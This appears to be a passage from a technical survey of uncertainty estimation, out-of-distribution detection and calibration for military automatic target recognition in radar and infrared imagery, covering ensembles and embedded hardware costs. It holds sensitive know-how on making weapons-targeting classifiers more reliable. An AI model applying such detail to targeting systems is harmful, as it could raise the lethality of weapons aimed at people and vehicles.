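| Unlisted vehicle | flag | flag | flag |
| Listed vehicle, new angle, correct label | accept | flag | accept |
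| Listed vehicle, new angle, wrong label | accept | flag | flag |
| Listed vehicle, familiar view, wrong label | accept | accept | flag |

The last column is closest to what an operator wants but the hardest to achieve, because a monitor that could identify every wrong label would need almost as much information as a better classifier. *TrustLoRA* notes that correctly classified objects in new conditions are hard to distinguish from new classes.

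Until such a monitor exists, the better choice for listed vehicles in new conditions depends on how much accuracy has dropped and what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct label is worth 1, a wrong label costs c, and abstaining is worth 0. If a share p of the labels is correct, accepting all of them is better than rejecting all of them when

$$c < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Inkawhich measured 81% accuracy at 30°. At that accuracy, accepting everything is better than rejecting everything as long as the harm from a wrong label is less than about 4.3 times the benefit of a correct one. Shaya found 26% accuracy when the nearest training angle was 45° away, which lowers the limit to 0.35 times. Ahmed and Courville's position is therefore reasonable for small changes of angle but hard to defend for large ones, at least with current classifiers. Unlisted vehicles weaken the case for accepting everything, because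 each one adds a wrong label.

One way to reduce the conflict is to use two alarms. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new classes and new conditions as different kinds of change that need separate detectors. One would report an object from a class the system was not trained on, and the other would report a change in conditions, such as nightfall, that may hurt performance. An operator could then respond differently to each, perhaps by sending a possible new vehicle to an analyst and taking another image if the angle is the problem.

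### Checking the recorded angle

The second alarm doesn't need a neural network to detect an unfamiliar viewing angle, because the radar already records the angle. Shaya proposes comparing the recorded angle with the nearest training angle for each candidate class and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

Each class needs its own check, because gaps in the training data can be hard to notice. Shaya trained networks on 40 civilian vehicle types, with training chips at two depression angles for thirty types and at only one for the other ten. He then tested the networks at the angle where those ten types were missing. He varied the ten so that every type was missing at least once.

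When the available angle was 15° and the test angle was 60°, the networks correctly labelled 9% of chips of the missing types, compared with 22% when no type had training chips at 60°. They labelled 89.5% of the missing types' chips as a type that did have training chips at 60°, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. Shaya suggests that the networks had learned to associate the appearance of a steep view with the types they had seen at that angle.

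A monitor based on distance in feature space could easily miss these errors, because the training set contains many chips at 60° and a chip of a type missing at that angle may lie close to some of them. Shaya describes the errors as confident identifications of the wrong vehicle, but his experiment counts labels and doesn't measure confidence, so how often a monitor would catch them is unknown. A check of each class's coverage would also have to include the other candidate classes, because the predicted class is usually a wrong one with good coverage at 60°.

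Other changes are harder to detect from the radar's records. When Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones, accuracy fell from 97% on the training scenes to 23% on the new ones. Hiding everything outside a square around the vehicle raised accuracy on the new scenes to 31%, so the new background caused part of the drop. The records give the image's location, but not how the ground there will affect the network or whether a crew has camouflaged its vehicle. The angle check also can't detect an unlisted vehicle when every listed type has training images at the same viewing angle.

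## Infrared experiments

Like a radar monitor, an infrared monitor has two conflicting requirements. It should reject unlisted vehicles but accept listed ones when the time of day, weather or distance changes. Recent infrared studies each test only part of this problem. Cuellar and colleagues tested unlisted military vehicles under familiar conditions, while other researchers tested image quality or calibration on people, cars and drones.

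### A second network for rejecting unlisted vehicles

Cuellar and colleagues used the mid-wave infrared images in the US Army database that DSIAC distributes. The images show nine types of military vehicle, a pickup and an SUV. The team resized each vehicle's image to 32 by 32 pixels. In the main test, they treated seven of the military types as known and the T72, the ZSU23, the pickup and the SUV as unknown.

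Their method, SCOUR, trains two networks on the known types. One is an ordinary classifier. The other learns by regression to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and training minimises the squared error. Unlike cross-entropy, squared error penalises any output above 1, so the second network has no incentive to keep enlarging its outputs. SCOUR combines the two networks as follows:

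1. Run validation images of each known class i through the second network, and compute the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of its outputs.
2. For a new image, normalise the second network's output for each class: s′_i = (s_i − μ_i)/σ_i.
3. Multiply each s′_i by the classifier's probability for that class.
4. Accept the class with the largest product if that product reaches a threshold. Otherwise report "unknown".

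The published rule has a problem with negative scores. Suppose there are three classes, each with a mean output of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the classifier gives three images the same probabilities: 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

| Image | Second network's outputs | Normalised | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, typical | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.5, −8.5, −9.0 | 0.45, −0.68, −0.18 |
| Known, slightly unusual | 0.85, 0.05, 0.00 | −0.5, −8.5, −9.0 | −0.45, −0.68, −0.18 |
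| Unknown | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | −3.0, −6.5, −7.5 | −2.70, −0.52, −0.15 |

Multiplying a negative score by a small probability brings it closer to zero. The largest product for the slightly unusual known image comes from the third class, which is the wrong class. That product is lower than the unknown image's largest product, so no threshold can accept the known image and reject the unknown one. Using only the product for the classifier's top class would solve this, since −0.45 is well above −2.70. Cuellar and colleagues don't explain how they handle negative scores, so anyone who rebuilds the method has to decide this first.

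### Results on three splits of the vehicles

The team compared SCOUR with three other methods. CAC trains a network to form a tight cluster for each class, ARPL + CS trains one with generated images that resemble possible unknowns, and Good Classifier uses softmax confidence from a carefully trained network. Each cell gives the AUROC for separating known from unknown vehicles and then the accuracy on known vehicles, both in percent.

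| Known / unknown types | ARPL + CS | CAC | Good Classifier | SCOUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military / four others | 56 / 58 | 76 / 82 | 80 / 80 | 90 / 83 |
| Tracked / wheeled | 61 / 28 | 67 / 76 | 53 / 78 | 79 / 79 |
| Wheeled / tracked | 45 / 55 | 53 / 80 | 80 / 76 | 87 / 70 |

SCOUR had the best AUROC on every split, but the comparison has weaknesses. ARPL + CS labelled only 28% of tracked vehicles correctly, compared with about 20% for random guessing among five types, so its training probably failed. When the wheeled vehicles were the known classes, SCOUR was less accurate than two of the other methods. The second network doesn't change the classifier, so that difference must come from how the team trained the classifier.

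The 90% AUROC also averages over four very different unknown types. If each type had equally many images and the pickup and SUV each reached 99%, the two military types, the T72 and ZSU23, would average only 81%. An operator cares most about the military types, but Cuellar and colleagues don't report results for each type.

Replacing the small network with a larger one, ResNet-18, raised accuracy from 82.9% to 83.8% but lowered the AUROC from 90% to 82%. The same trade-off appeared on CIFAR-10, with six animal classes known and four vehicle classes unknown. This runs against a finding the team cites from Vaze and colleagues, that better classifiers also tend to be better at rejecting unknowns. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose a recogniser.

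The CIFAR-10 comparison with other methods needs care because each of those methods has the same digits for accuracy and AUROC: 78.13% and 0.7813, 71.56% and 0.7156, and 74.79% and 0.7479. All three pairs are very unlikely to match by chance, so somebody probably copied one column into the other. The infrared figures don't show this pattern.

### Accuracy on degraded infrared images

An infrared detector must find a target before its label can be checked. *WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) tested detection by applying 14 artificial corruptions to two public sets of thermal images. LLVIP shows pedestrians from surveillance cameras, and FLIR shows street scenes from a car.

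There are few large infrared datasets, so engineers usually start with a detector trained on colour photographs and retrain it on infrared images. Medeiros and colleagues compared full retraining with two alternatives. One retrains only the last layers. The other, their own method, averages the weights θ of the original detector and the fully retrained one:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{colour}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{infrared}}$$

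The table gives average precision in percent for the Faster R-CNN detector on the pedestrian images at the strongest corruption level, with λ = 0.5. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Images | Colour training only | Full retraining | Last layers only | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 71 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
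| Low contrast | 47 | 0 | 52 | 11 |
| Snow | 34 | 13 | 70 | 66 |
| Changed brightness | 42 | 35 | 71 | 82 |
| Mean of 14 corruptions | 41 | 56 | 71 | 75 |

Full retraining reduced the detector's score on low-contrast images from 47%, its score before any training on infrared images, to zero. The people were therefore still detectable, and retraining caused the failure. Lowering λ to 0.2 raised the averaged detector's score on low-contrast images to 51% and kept 94% on unaltered images, but an engineer has to choose λ before knowing the conditions in which the camera will be used.

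Artificially low contrast is also an easier test than real low contrast. Software that lowers contrast shrinks the signal and the sensor noise together, so the signal-to-noise ratio hardly changes. When a real target cools to nearly the temperature of the ground, its signal shrinks but the noise does not, so the ratio falls.

Medeiros and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results can't show whether it fell as the detectors failed. A missed target is a problem for any monitor that checks labels, because the detector produces no box or score for the monitor to examine.

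### What counts as a correct detection

Calibration is harder to define for a detector than for a classifier. A classifier's label is right or wrong, but a detector's box can be slightly misplaced. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A detection with the right class typically counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. If the two boxes have the same width w and height h, and the predicted one is off by d_x and d_y pixels, then

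$$\text{IoU} = \frac{(w-d_x)(h-d_y)}{2wh-(w-d_x)(h-d_y)}$$

A predicted box that is off by two pixels horizontally and one vertically has an IoU of 0.87 if it measures 32 by 96 pixels, but only 0.30 if it measures 4 by 12. Zhang and Su (2026) argue in *Correctness Metric Matters* that this makes IoU a poor target for calibrating detectors of tiny objects. If training treats a well-centred box as wrong, the detector learns to be less confident in it.

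They propose a score based on distance, the normalised Wasserstein distance (NWD). For boxes of equal size it is

$$\text{NWD} = e^{-\sqrt{d_x^2+d_y^2}\,/\,C}$$

They set C to 15.6 pixels, the typical size of a person in their data. With this value, the same error gives an NWD of 0.87 for both boxes. Among detections with an IoU below 0.5, 83.8% had an NWD above 0.5.

That figure partly reflects a lenient distance score. An NWD of 0.5 allows an error of 15.6 × log 2, or about 10.8 pixels. A predicted box could therefore completely miss a person four pixels wide and still count as correct. This may be acceptable for a search team but not for a weapon that steers towards the centre of the box.

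Zhang and Su tested both scores on HIT-UAV, a set of 2,898 thermal images taken from drones at heights of 60 to 130 m. A typical person in it covers 12 by 19 pixels. They trained a detector with an extra loss term |p − y|, where p is the confidence and y is either the IoU or the NWD. They then measured the mean gap between confidence and correctness, in percentage points, for images with low, medium and high target contrast:

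| Correctness judged by | No extra term | IoU term | NWD term |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 6.9 / 6.5 / 6.5 | 7.6 / 7.3 / 6.8 | 7.1 / 7.2 / 6.7 |
| NWD | 8.8 / 9.0 / 9.1 | 9.6 / 9.9 / 9.5 | 8.6 / 9.1 / 8.7 |
| Centre within 3 pixels | 10.5 / 12.3 / 13.2 | 12.0 / 14.1 / 13.8 | 11.1 / 12.6 / 13.1 |

The NWD term did better than the IoU term in all nine comparisons, but it did better than the ordinary detector in only three. Training for calibration with IoU made results worse, and switching to NWD reversed most of that harm.

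The measure also differs from the expected calibration error. Suppose ten detections each have 80% confidence, and eight are perfect and two are false. Their calibration error is zero, but the mean gap is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 points. A low mean gap is therefore a stricter requirement than calibration, because each box's confidence must be close to that box's own score.

Isotonic regression, a correction applied after training, worked at least as well. It replaces each confidence with a value from a rising step function fitted on validation data. It cut the IoU-based gaps of the detector trained with the IoU term to 6.7, 6.4 and 6.1 points. Zhang and Su also cite Kuzucu and colleagues, who found that isotonic regression beat a leading training-time method by more than 7 points on ordinary photographs. Kuzucu and colleagues also criticised common evaluations of detector calibration for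 ignoring missed objects. The HIT-UAV measure has the same weakness, since it leaves out every image in which the detector found nothing.

### How target contrast affects calibration

The evidence is mixed on whether confidence is least reliable for faint targets. In the table above, the ordinary detector's gap was largest at low contrast when IoU defined correctness, but at high contrast under the other two definitions.

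The averaging method also affects the measured calibration error. Low-contrast images in HIT-UAV produced many false boxes with very low confidence, each of which adds almost nothing to the error. In a separate comparison, low-contrast images had the largest error when every image counted equally (7.3 points, against 6.2 at high contrast) but the smallest when Zhang and Su used a standard measure that counts every box equally (3.9 against 7.4). On the FLIR street images, both rankings were reversed. A claim that a detector is well calibrated at low contrast therefore means little without the definition of correctness and the averaging rule.

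The background has a clearer effect on confidence. Zhang and Su cut people out of low-contrast images and pasted them into high-contrast ones. After subtracting the effect of pasting, confidence rose by 15 percentage points on average. Doing the reverse lowered it by 11 points. Each person's pixels stayed the same, so the detector's confidence depended partly on the background. These averages come from only 44 and 36 pasted people, respectively.

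In another experiment, Zhang and Su divided the training images into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and changed the brightness and contrast of each block at random. This weakened the link between target and background. The IoU-based gaps fell from 6.9, 6.5 and 6.5 points to 5.2, 5.0 and 4.9, a larger reduction than the NWD term gave, while average precision fell by only 0.9 points. They treat the method as a diagnostic tool, but it looks like a promising way to train infrared detectors.

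Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, studied the same link with cameras that record temperature in degrees. They gave a person detector the temperature difference between each candidate box and the ring around it as an extra input. With the true differences, the expected calibration error was 14.2 points. It fell to about 5 points both when they removed the absolute scale by subtracting the average difference and when they shuffled the values within each target. Temperature scaling removed most of the extra error due to the absolute scale, but the extra error relative to the shuffled values remained.

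This result may depend on the design of the detector, which multiplies the network's evidence by a factor that grows with the temperature difference. A warm object therefore increases the network's certainty, whether or not the object is a person. The benefit for detection is also doubtful. True temperatures gave an average precision 2.2 points higher than differences taken from the grey-scale image, but random numbers gave a precision 3.4 points higher than true temperatures.

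### Does predicted uncertainty reveal a badly placed box?

A detector can also predict how uncertain it is about the position of its box. Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, tested this on paired infrared and colour videos of drones. For each of a box's four coordinates, their networks predict a value μ and a variance σ², and training on the true value t minimises

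$$\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

For a given error, this is smallest when σ² equals the squared error. The network should therefore learn to predict a large variance for images where it tends to place the box badly. A separate output gives the network's uncertainty about whether the object is a drone.

The table shows how well each signal separated badly placed boxes (IoU below 0.5) from good ones, as an AUROC averaged over three training runs.

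| Signal | Infrared | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted box variance | 56% | 75% |
| Uncertainty about the class | 76% | 66% |

In infrared, box variance was little better than chance at telling good boxes from bad ones. Its mean was 0.022 for good boxes and 0.030 for bad ones, compared with 0.025 and 0.050 in colour. Suttorp and colleagues suspected that infrared targets covered too few pixels, so they divided the frames by target size. The infrared AUROC was 61% for small targets, 58% for medium ones and 62% for large ones, which rules out size as the main cause. They think the weaker texture of thermal images is the more likely cause, but they haven't tested this.

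Uncertainty about the class did better in infrared, although its AUROC varied by about 8 points between training runs. Worryingly, it also failed in low light, where the infrared detector outperformed the colour one but tended to be more certain when its boxes were worse.

The team then combined both cameras and added a rule to suppress detections whose combined uncertainty exceeded a threshold. With the main fusion methods, the rule never suppressed a detection, because the uncertainty never rose above 0.046 on the validation frames where the rule could apply, and the lowest threshold tried was 0.05. One reason is that the system treats a camera that detects no drone as providing no evidence, so its result can't conflict with a detection from the other camera.

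Suttorp and colleagues warn against relying on the combined system's low calibration error of 5.7 points for reporting a drone. The test set has 73 frames with a drone for every frame without one, so a system that reported a drone in every frame with 98.6% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated, even though it would be wrong on every frame without a drone. The combined system falsely reported a drone in 31% of the frames without one, compared with 11% for the infrared camera alone.

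### Physical limits and failures of method

Thermal crossover occurs when a target and its background have nearly the same temperature, so an infrared camera records little difference between them. Suttorp and colleagues grouped their crossover videos by difficulty. Accuracy here is a score from 0 to 1 that combines box overlap with a penalty for missed drones. Calibration error is in percentage points.

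| Crossover | Infrared accuracy | Colour accuracy | Infrared calibration error | Colour calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Medium | 0.61 | 0.58 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.41 | 21.8 | 14.1 |

Confidence became much less reliable on the hard videos, when an operator would need it most. Crossover can't explain all of the decline, because the colour camera, which doesn't measure heat, lost slightly more accuracy than the infrared camera. The hard videos must also be difficult in other ways. When crossover erases the target, the useful responses are to abstain, use another sensor or wait for temperatures to change.

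Low contrast in infrared images has physical causes, but processing also contributes. Most systems convert temperatures to 256 grey levels before passing them to the network. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this conversion roughly doubles the noise variance, so keeping the original temperatures would preserve some faint targets. The retrained pedestrian detector scored zero because of its training, since other versions still detected about half of the people.

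Distance physically limits how many pixels a target covers. The camera behind the US Army images has 28-micrometre pixels and a 300 mm lens, so a vehicle 7 m long spans about 75 pixels from the side at 1 km and 15 pixels at 5 km. Resizing to 32 by 32, as Cuellar and colleagues did, discards detail from near vehicles and can't add any to distant ones. The low IoU of a well-centred box on a tiny target, however, results from how correctness is defined, so a monitor that uses IoU may reject usable detections for that reason alone.

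### How far the results apply to military vehicles

The geometry applies directly to vehicles. From the side at 5 km, a vehicle 7 m long and a little over 2 m high covers about 15 by 5 pixels, fewer than a typical person in the drone images. A one-pixel vertical error lowers its IoU to 0.67, compared with 0.90 for the person. The background probably affects confidence for vehicles too, since vehicle detectors also learn from the surroundings of their targets, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

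Temperature patterns are less comparable. People keep a core temperature of about 37 °C, although clothing hides part of their heat. A vehicle may have a hot engine, sun-warmed armour or no heat of its own after a cold night, and its crew can cover or cool it. The calibration error for tanks therefore can't be predicted from the error measured on people. Drones are often seen against the sky, so results on them are of little use for predicting performance on vehicles among warm rocks and trees.

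The detection tasks also differ from target recognition. The HIT-UAV and drone studies each looked for a single kind of object, so their detectors could not confuse a T72 with a BMP2 with high confidence. None of the studies of people and drones included unlisted vehicle types. Cuellar and colleagues included them, but changed only the vehicle types between splits and did not measure calibration.

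A more informative test would leave out vehicle types and also change the time of day or the distance. The US Army images would allow this because they cover both day and night at 1 to 5 km. The radar results suggest that a monitor would probably struggle with this test, since known vehicles at a new angle scored about the same as unknown ones in Inkawhich's tests. An AUROC of 90% under familiar conditions will not help the operator much if a cold T72 at 4 km scores like an unlisted vehicle.

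## Ensembles and Bayesian approximations on limited hardware

Most of the monitors described so far take their score from one trained network, so they miss an unlisted vehicle if that network gives it features like those of a listed one. A second network, trained from a different random start, may give the same vehicle different features. Training pushes both networks toward the same answers on the training chips, but not on a vehicle that neither has seen. Their disagreement could therefore be used to detect unlisted vehicles, but the computer on the aircraft or missile would have to run several networks.

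### Measuring disagreement

The entropy of a prediction, H(p) = −Σ p log p, measures how widely it spreads its probability. It is zero if one class has all the probability and log K if K classes have equal shares. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For M networks that give a chip the predictions p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾, mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy:

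$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p^{(m)}\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

The table works this out for two networks and two classes, T72 and BMP2.

| Predictions of the two networks | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.98) | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.595 |
| (0.50, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.98, 0.02) and (0.98, 0.02) | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |

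In the top row, the networks make confident but conflicting predictions, which gives a mutual information of about 0.60 nats. In the middle row, they all assign the chip about equal probability of belonging to either class. The average prediction is (0.50, 0.50) in both rows, so its entropy can't distinguish them, but mutual information can.

If the chip in the bottom row shows a bulldozer, both networks are wrong with 98% confidence. Mutual information is zero and entropy is low, so no score computed from these predictions can reveal the error. Such shared errors are plausible because ensemble members usually have the same design and training data.

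### Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar images?

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested this on photographs. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and used nine other image collections as unknowns. The table gives averages over the nine collections, in percent.

| Score | Networks | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
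| Entropy | 1 | 86.0 | 62.1 |
| Energy | 1 | 88.6 | 47.7 |
| Mutual information | 5 | 83.5 | 78.8 |
| Average entropy | 5 | 88.1 | 57.5 |
| Average energy | 5 | 90.2 | 43.4 |

Mutual information from five networks did worse than the entropy of one. This is because mutual information is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. The first term can't exceed log K, where K is the number of classes, so higher individual entropies lower the limit on mutual information. For example, if two networks each split their probability 70% to 30% between two classes, their average entropy is 0.61 nats, so their mutual information is at most 0.08 nats even if they prefer different classes. An unfamiliar image often makes each network unsure, which leaves little room for measurable disagreement.

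Mutual information did best on a collection of images that a trained network mislabels with high confidence. Softmax confidence misses these errors, so mutual information may still be worth computing as a second score.

Xia and Bouganis offer another explanation for why ensembles help, which is that each network makes different mistakes when it separates known from unknown images, and averaging the scores cancels some of them. The choice of score mattered more than the number of networks, since one network with the energy score beat five with average entropy. When the unknown classes resembled the known ones, as a tank missing from the target list would, every score accepted at least 80% of the unknowns at the FPR95 threshold.

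### What varies, what needs training and how many passes

Bayesian methods replace the single trained network with a distribution over possible networks. Calculating this distribution exactly is impossible for networks of useful size, so engineers choose among approximations.

| Method | What varies | Training | Passes per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | all weights | one full training per member | one per member, often 5 |
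| Monte Carlo dropout | which units are off | none extra if the network has dropout | about 3 to 100 |
| Variational network | weights drawn from learned distributions | one, with twice the parameters | about 30 or more |
| Last-layer Laplace | weights of the last layer | none, only a calculation on the training chips | 1 |
| SNGP | output of a modified last layer | one, with constraints on the layers | 1 |

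Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero, which engineers normally do only during training to reduce overfitting. Leaving it on in operation gives a slightly different prediction on each pass. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this works on already trained networks but is a coarse approximation that often underestimates the model's uncertainty.

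A variational network stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight and draws new weights for every pass. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on MSTAR, though they used mutual information to detect deliberately manipulated images. According to *Enabling Uncertainty Estimation in Iterative Neural Networks* (2024), earlier comparisons found ensembles more reliable than dropout in many situations, and Bayesian networks rarely outperformed them. Ovadia and colleagues' results under distribution shift also favoured ensembles.

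The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around the trained weights, wide in directions that the training chips constrain only weakly. Its last-layer form does this for the final weights alone. With two classes, let z be the gap between the logits and v the variance of that gap. A standard approximation to the averaged confidence is

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}}$$

With a logit gap of 4 and a variance of 4, the Laplace approximation gives a confidence of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the ordinary softmax. If the feature vector becomes ten times longer, the gap grows to 40 and the variance to 400. The softmax confidence is then practically 1, but the Laplace confidence is 0.96 and stays there however long the vector gets. This prevents the growth in confidence toward 1 that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. It doesn't help with a bulldozer whose features match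 a T72's, because both get the same gap and variance.

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) tries to prevent such matches. Many networks have residual layers, which add a correction f(x) to their input x. SNGP restricts the weights so that f changes by at most c times as much as its input. If c is below 1, then for any two inputs

$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (x+f(x))-(x'+f(x'))\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

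Different images can't map to the same features. The last layer is an approximate Gaussian process whose variance grows with distance from the training chips.

The guarantee is weak in a deep network. With c = 0.5, ten layers can still shrink a distance about a thousandfold. The guarantee also applies to distances between radar images, which depend on speckle and viewing angle as well as on the vehicle.

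### Twenty-five networks trained on simulated radar images

Flynn and colleagues asked whether computing power can make up for a shortage of measured radar data. Their dataset, SAMPLE+, adds MSTAR vehicles to SAMPLE. They trained on simulated chips plus 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 measured ones, and for each amount they trained 25 ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random initial weights. The test chips were all measured, and some showed vehicle types absent from training.

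Their loss controls the length of the feature vector h, which has 128 entries. To a classification term J, it adds a penalty that depends on whether the chip shows one of the ten listed targets or one of the three other vehicles labelled "unknown":

$$L = J + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(50-\lVert h\rVert,\,0)^2 & \text{listed target} \\ \lVert h\rVert^2 & \text{other vehicle}\end{cases}$$

Training should give targets vectors of length 50 or more and other vehicles vectors near zero. For the other vehicles, J also pushes the class probabilities towards equality, as outlier exposure does. The monitor averages the vector's length over all the networks and rejects the chip if the average falls below a threshold.

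The team combined the class predictions either by averaging the networks' logits before the softmax or by feeding all the outputs into a small additional network. Figures are in percent, and overall accuracy counts rejecting an unlisted vehicle as correct.

| Measure | Measured training chips | 1 network | 25, averaged | 25, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0 | 82.3 | 79.7 | 81.3 |
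| AUROC | 250 | 91.2 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| Accuracy on listed targets | 0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 32.5 |
| Accuracy on listed targets | 250 | 86.2 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| Overall accuracy | 0 | 41.2 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 250 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.3 |

Measured data helped much more than extra networks. Adding 250 measured chips, or about 19 per vehicle type, raised a single network's accuracy on listed targets by 43 points and its AUROC by 9. Going from one network to 25 then added 6 points of accuracy and 4 of AUROC. Most of that accuracy gain came from the first few extra networks, while AUROC kept rising slowly up to 25.

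When trained without measured chips, the ensemble was less accurate than a single network. Averaging cancels errors only if the networks make different ones. Suppose 30% of the networks label a chip correctly and 50% all give it the same wrong label. A network picked at random is right 30% of the time, but a vote among many is almost always wrong. Networks trained on the same flawed simulation are likely to share errors like this. Better training can improve accuracy more than adding members, since Rainey and colleagues' single networks, trained with added noise, were far more accurate on measured chips.

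Flynn and colleagues write that the ensemble improved AUROC for every amount of measured data, but their table shows a fall from 82.3 to 79.7% with no measured data. That fall may be due to chance, because the baseline is a single network. The two ways of combining predictions should also have the same AUROC, because the monitor's score depends only on the feature vectors, which neither way changes. The reported values are 79.7 and 81.3%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. This suggests that differences of two or three points mean little here.

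The overall accuracy may also be overstated, because the team chose the threshold that best separates listed targets from other vehicles and doesn't mention using separate data to choose it. If they used the test vehicles, an engineer should expect lower accuracy in the field. Even with this threshold, many unlisted vehicles passed as targets, and the averaged ensemble labelled them mainly as two of the ten target types.

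Averaging feature length across networks does not measure their disagreement. Suppose two networks both give a chip a vector of length 50, but one labels it T72 and the other BMP2, each with 98% confidence. Mutual information is 0.60 nats, yet the monitor accepts the chip. If both vectors have length 10, the monitor rejects the chip even if the labels agree and mutual information is zero. The gain in AUROC therefore fits Xia and Bouganis's explanation that averaging cancels the mistakes of individual detectors. It is not evidence that disagreement reveals unlisted vehicles, although researchers could test that with the same 25 networks.

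### Five networks against one

Five separate networks need five times the memory and arithmetic of one. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so one copy takes about 45 MB at four bytes per weight, and five take about 225 MB. Storing each weight in one byte reduces the total for five to about 56 MB. If the processor runs the networks in turn, the delay is also five times as long. Parallel hardware can shorten the delay, but the energy per image chip remains about five times as high.

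Dropout needs less memory than an ensemble but takes longer at inference. *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis* (2024), which tested image synthesis rather than recognition, lists 72 MB for a dropout network and 1,440 MB for an ensemble of 20. A hundred dropout passes took 77 milliseconds, compared with 32 for the ensemble. Training took 18 hours for the dropout network and 235 for the ensemble.

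*Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (Klein, Selker and colleagues, 2025) measures latency on ARM processors of the kind found in small single-board computers. Its proposed method passes a mean and a variance for every unit through the network once, so it needs no repeated sampling. The table shows the time to process one small image with ResNet-18. The figure for five networks was calculated by multiplying the measured time for one network by five.

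| Version | Cortex-A72 | Cortex-A76 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, untuned code | 980 ms | 490 ms |
| Ordinary network, tuned code | 35 ms | 13 ms |
| Five ordinary networks, tuned code | 175 ms | 65 ms |
| Single probabilistic pass, tuned code | 763 ms | 158 ms |
| Variational network, 30 samples | 29,075 ms | 14,742 ms |

Klein and colleagues report that their method, a single probabilistic pass, is 38 times faster than the variational network on the A72, and up to about 3,900 times faster for a much smaller network. Most of that speedup probably comes from software, because the variational network ran in Pyro, a general programming library, while the team compiled and tuned the code for the others. Thirty passes of the tuned ordinary network would take about 1,050 ms, so a variational network with equally good code might be only slightly slower than the probabilistic pass. An ensemble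 of five tuned ordinary networks would be more than four times faster than that pass. It would also be faster than one untuned network, since tuning made the ordinary network 28 times faster.

Energy figures are scarcer, and there seems to be no public measurement of the energy that a five-member ensemble uses for target recognition, but an experiment on different hardware-accelerated networks allows an estimate. Fan, Ferianc and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance FPGA-based Accelerator for Bayesian Neural Networks*, ran Monte Carlo dropout on an FPGA, a device whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. A hundred full passes of a slimmed-down ResNet-18 took 45 ms on a board that draws 45 W, or about 0.45 ms and 20 millijoules per pass. Five passes would use about 100 millijoules. At 100 image chips a second, one network would need about 2 W and five would need about 10 W, not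 counting the power that the board draws while idle.

An FPGA can offset some of the extra delay. *Accurate, Low-latency, Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition on FPGA* (2023) reports that its radar classifier ran 14.8 times faster on an FPGA than on a CPU and 2.5 times faster than on a GPU. Running five such classifiers one after another on the FPGA would take about a third as long as running one on the CPU and twice as long as running one on the GPU.

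### Repeating only the last layers

If dropout acts only in the last layers, the hardware can run the earlier layers once, store the result and repeat only the last layers. When only the last layer varied, this cut the time for Fan and colleagues' hundred passes from 45 ms to 1.2 ms. They also compared other settings on CIFAR-10 and recorded the average entropy on random noise, where a good monitor's uncertainty should be high. The maximum entropy for ten classes is 2.30 nats.

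| Layers with dropout | Passes | Delay | Accuracy | Calibration error | Entropy on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 3 | 0.47 ms | 92.8% | 4.9 points | 0.36 |
| Last two thirds | 3 | 1.20 ms | 90.0% | 1.1 points | 1.05 |
| Last half | 100 | 32.0 ms | 91.1% | 2.7 points | 1.27 |

An entropy of 0.36 nats corresponds to about 94% confidence in one class with the rest spread evenly, so the setting that used the least compute still gave high-confidence predictions on noise. Applying dropout to two thirds of the layers helped considerably without extra passes, but accuracy fell by almost 3 points.

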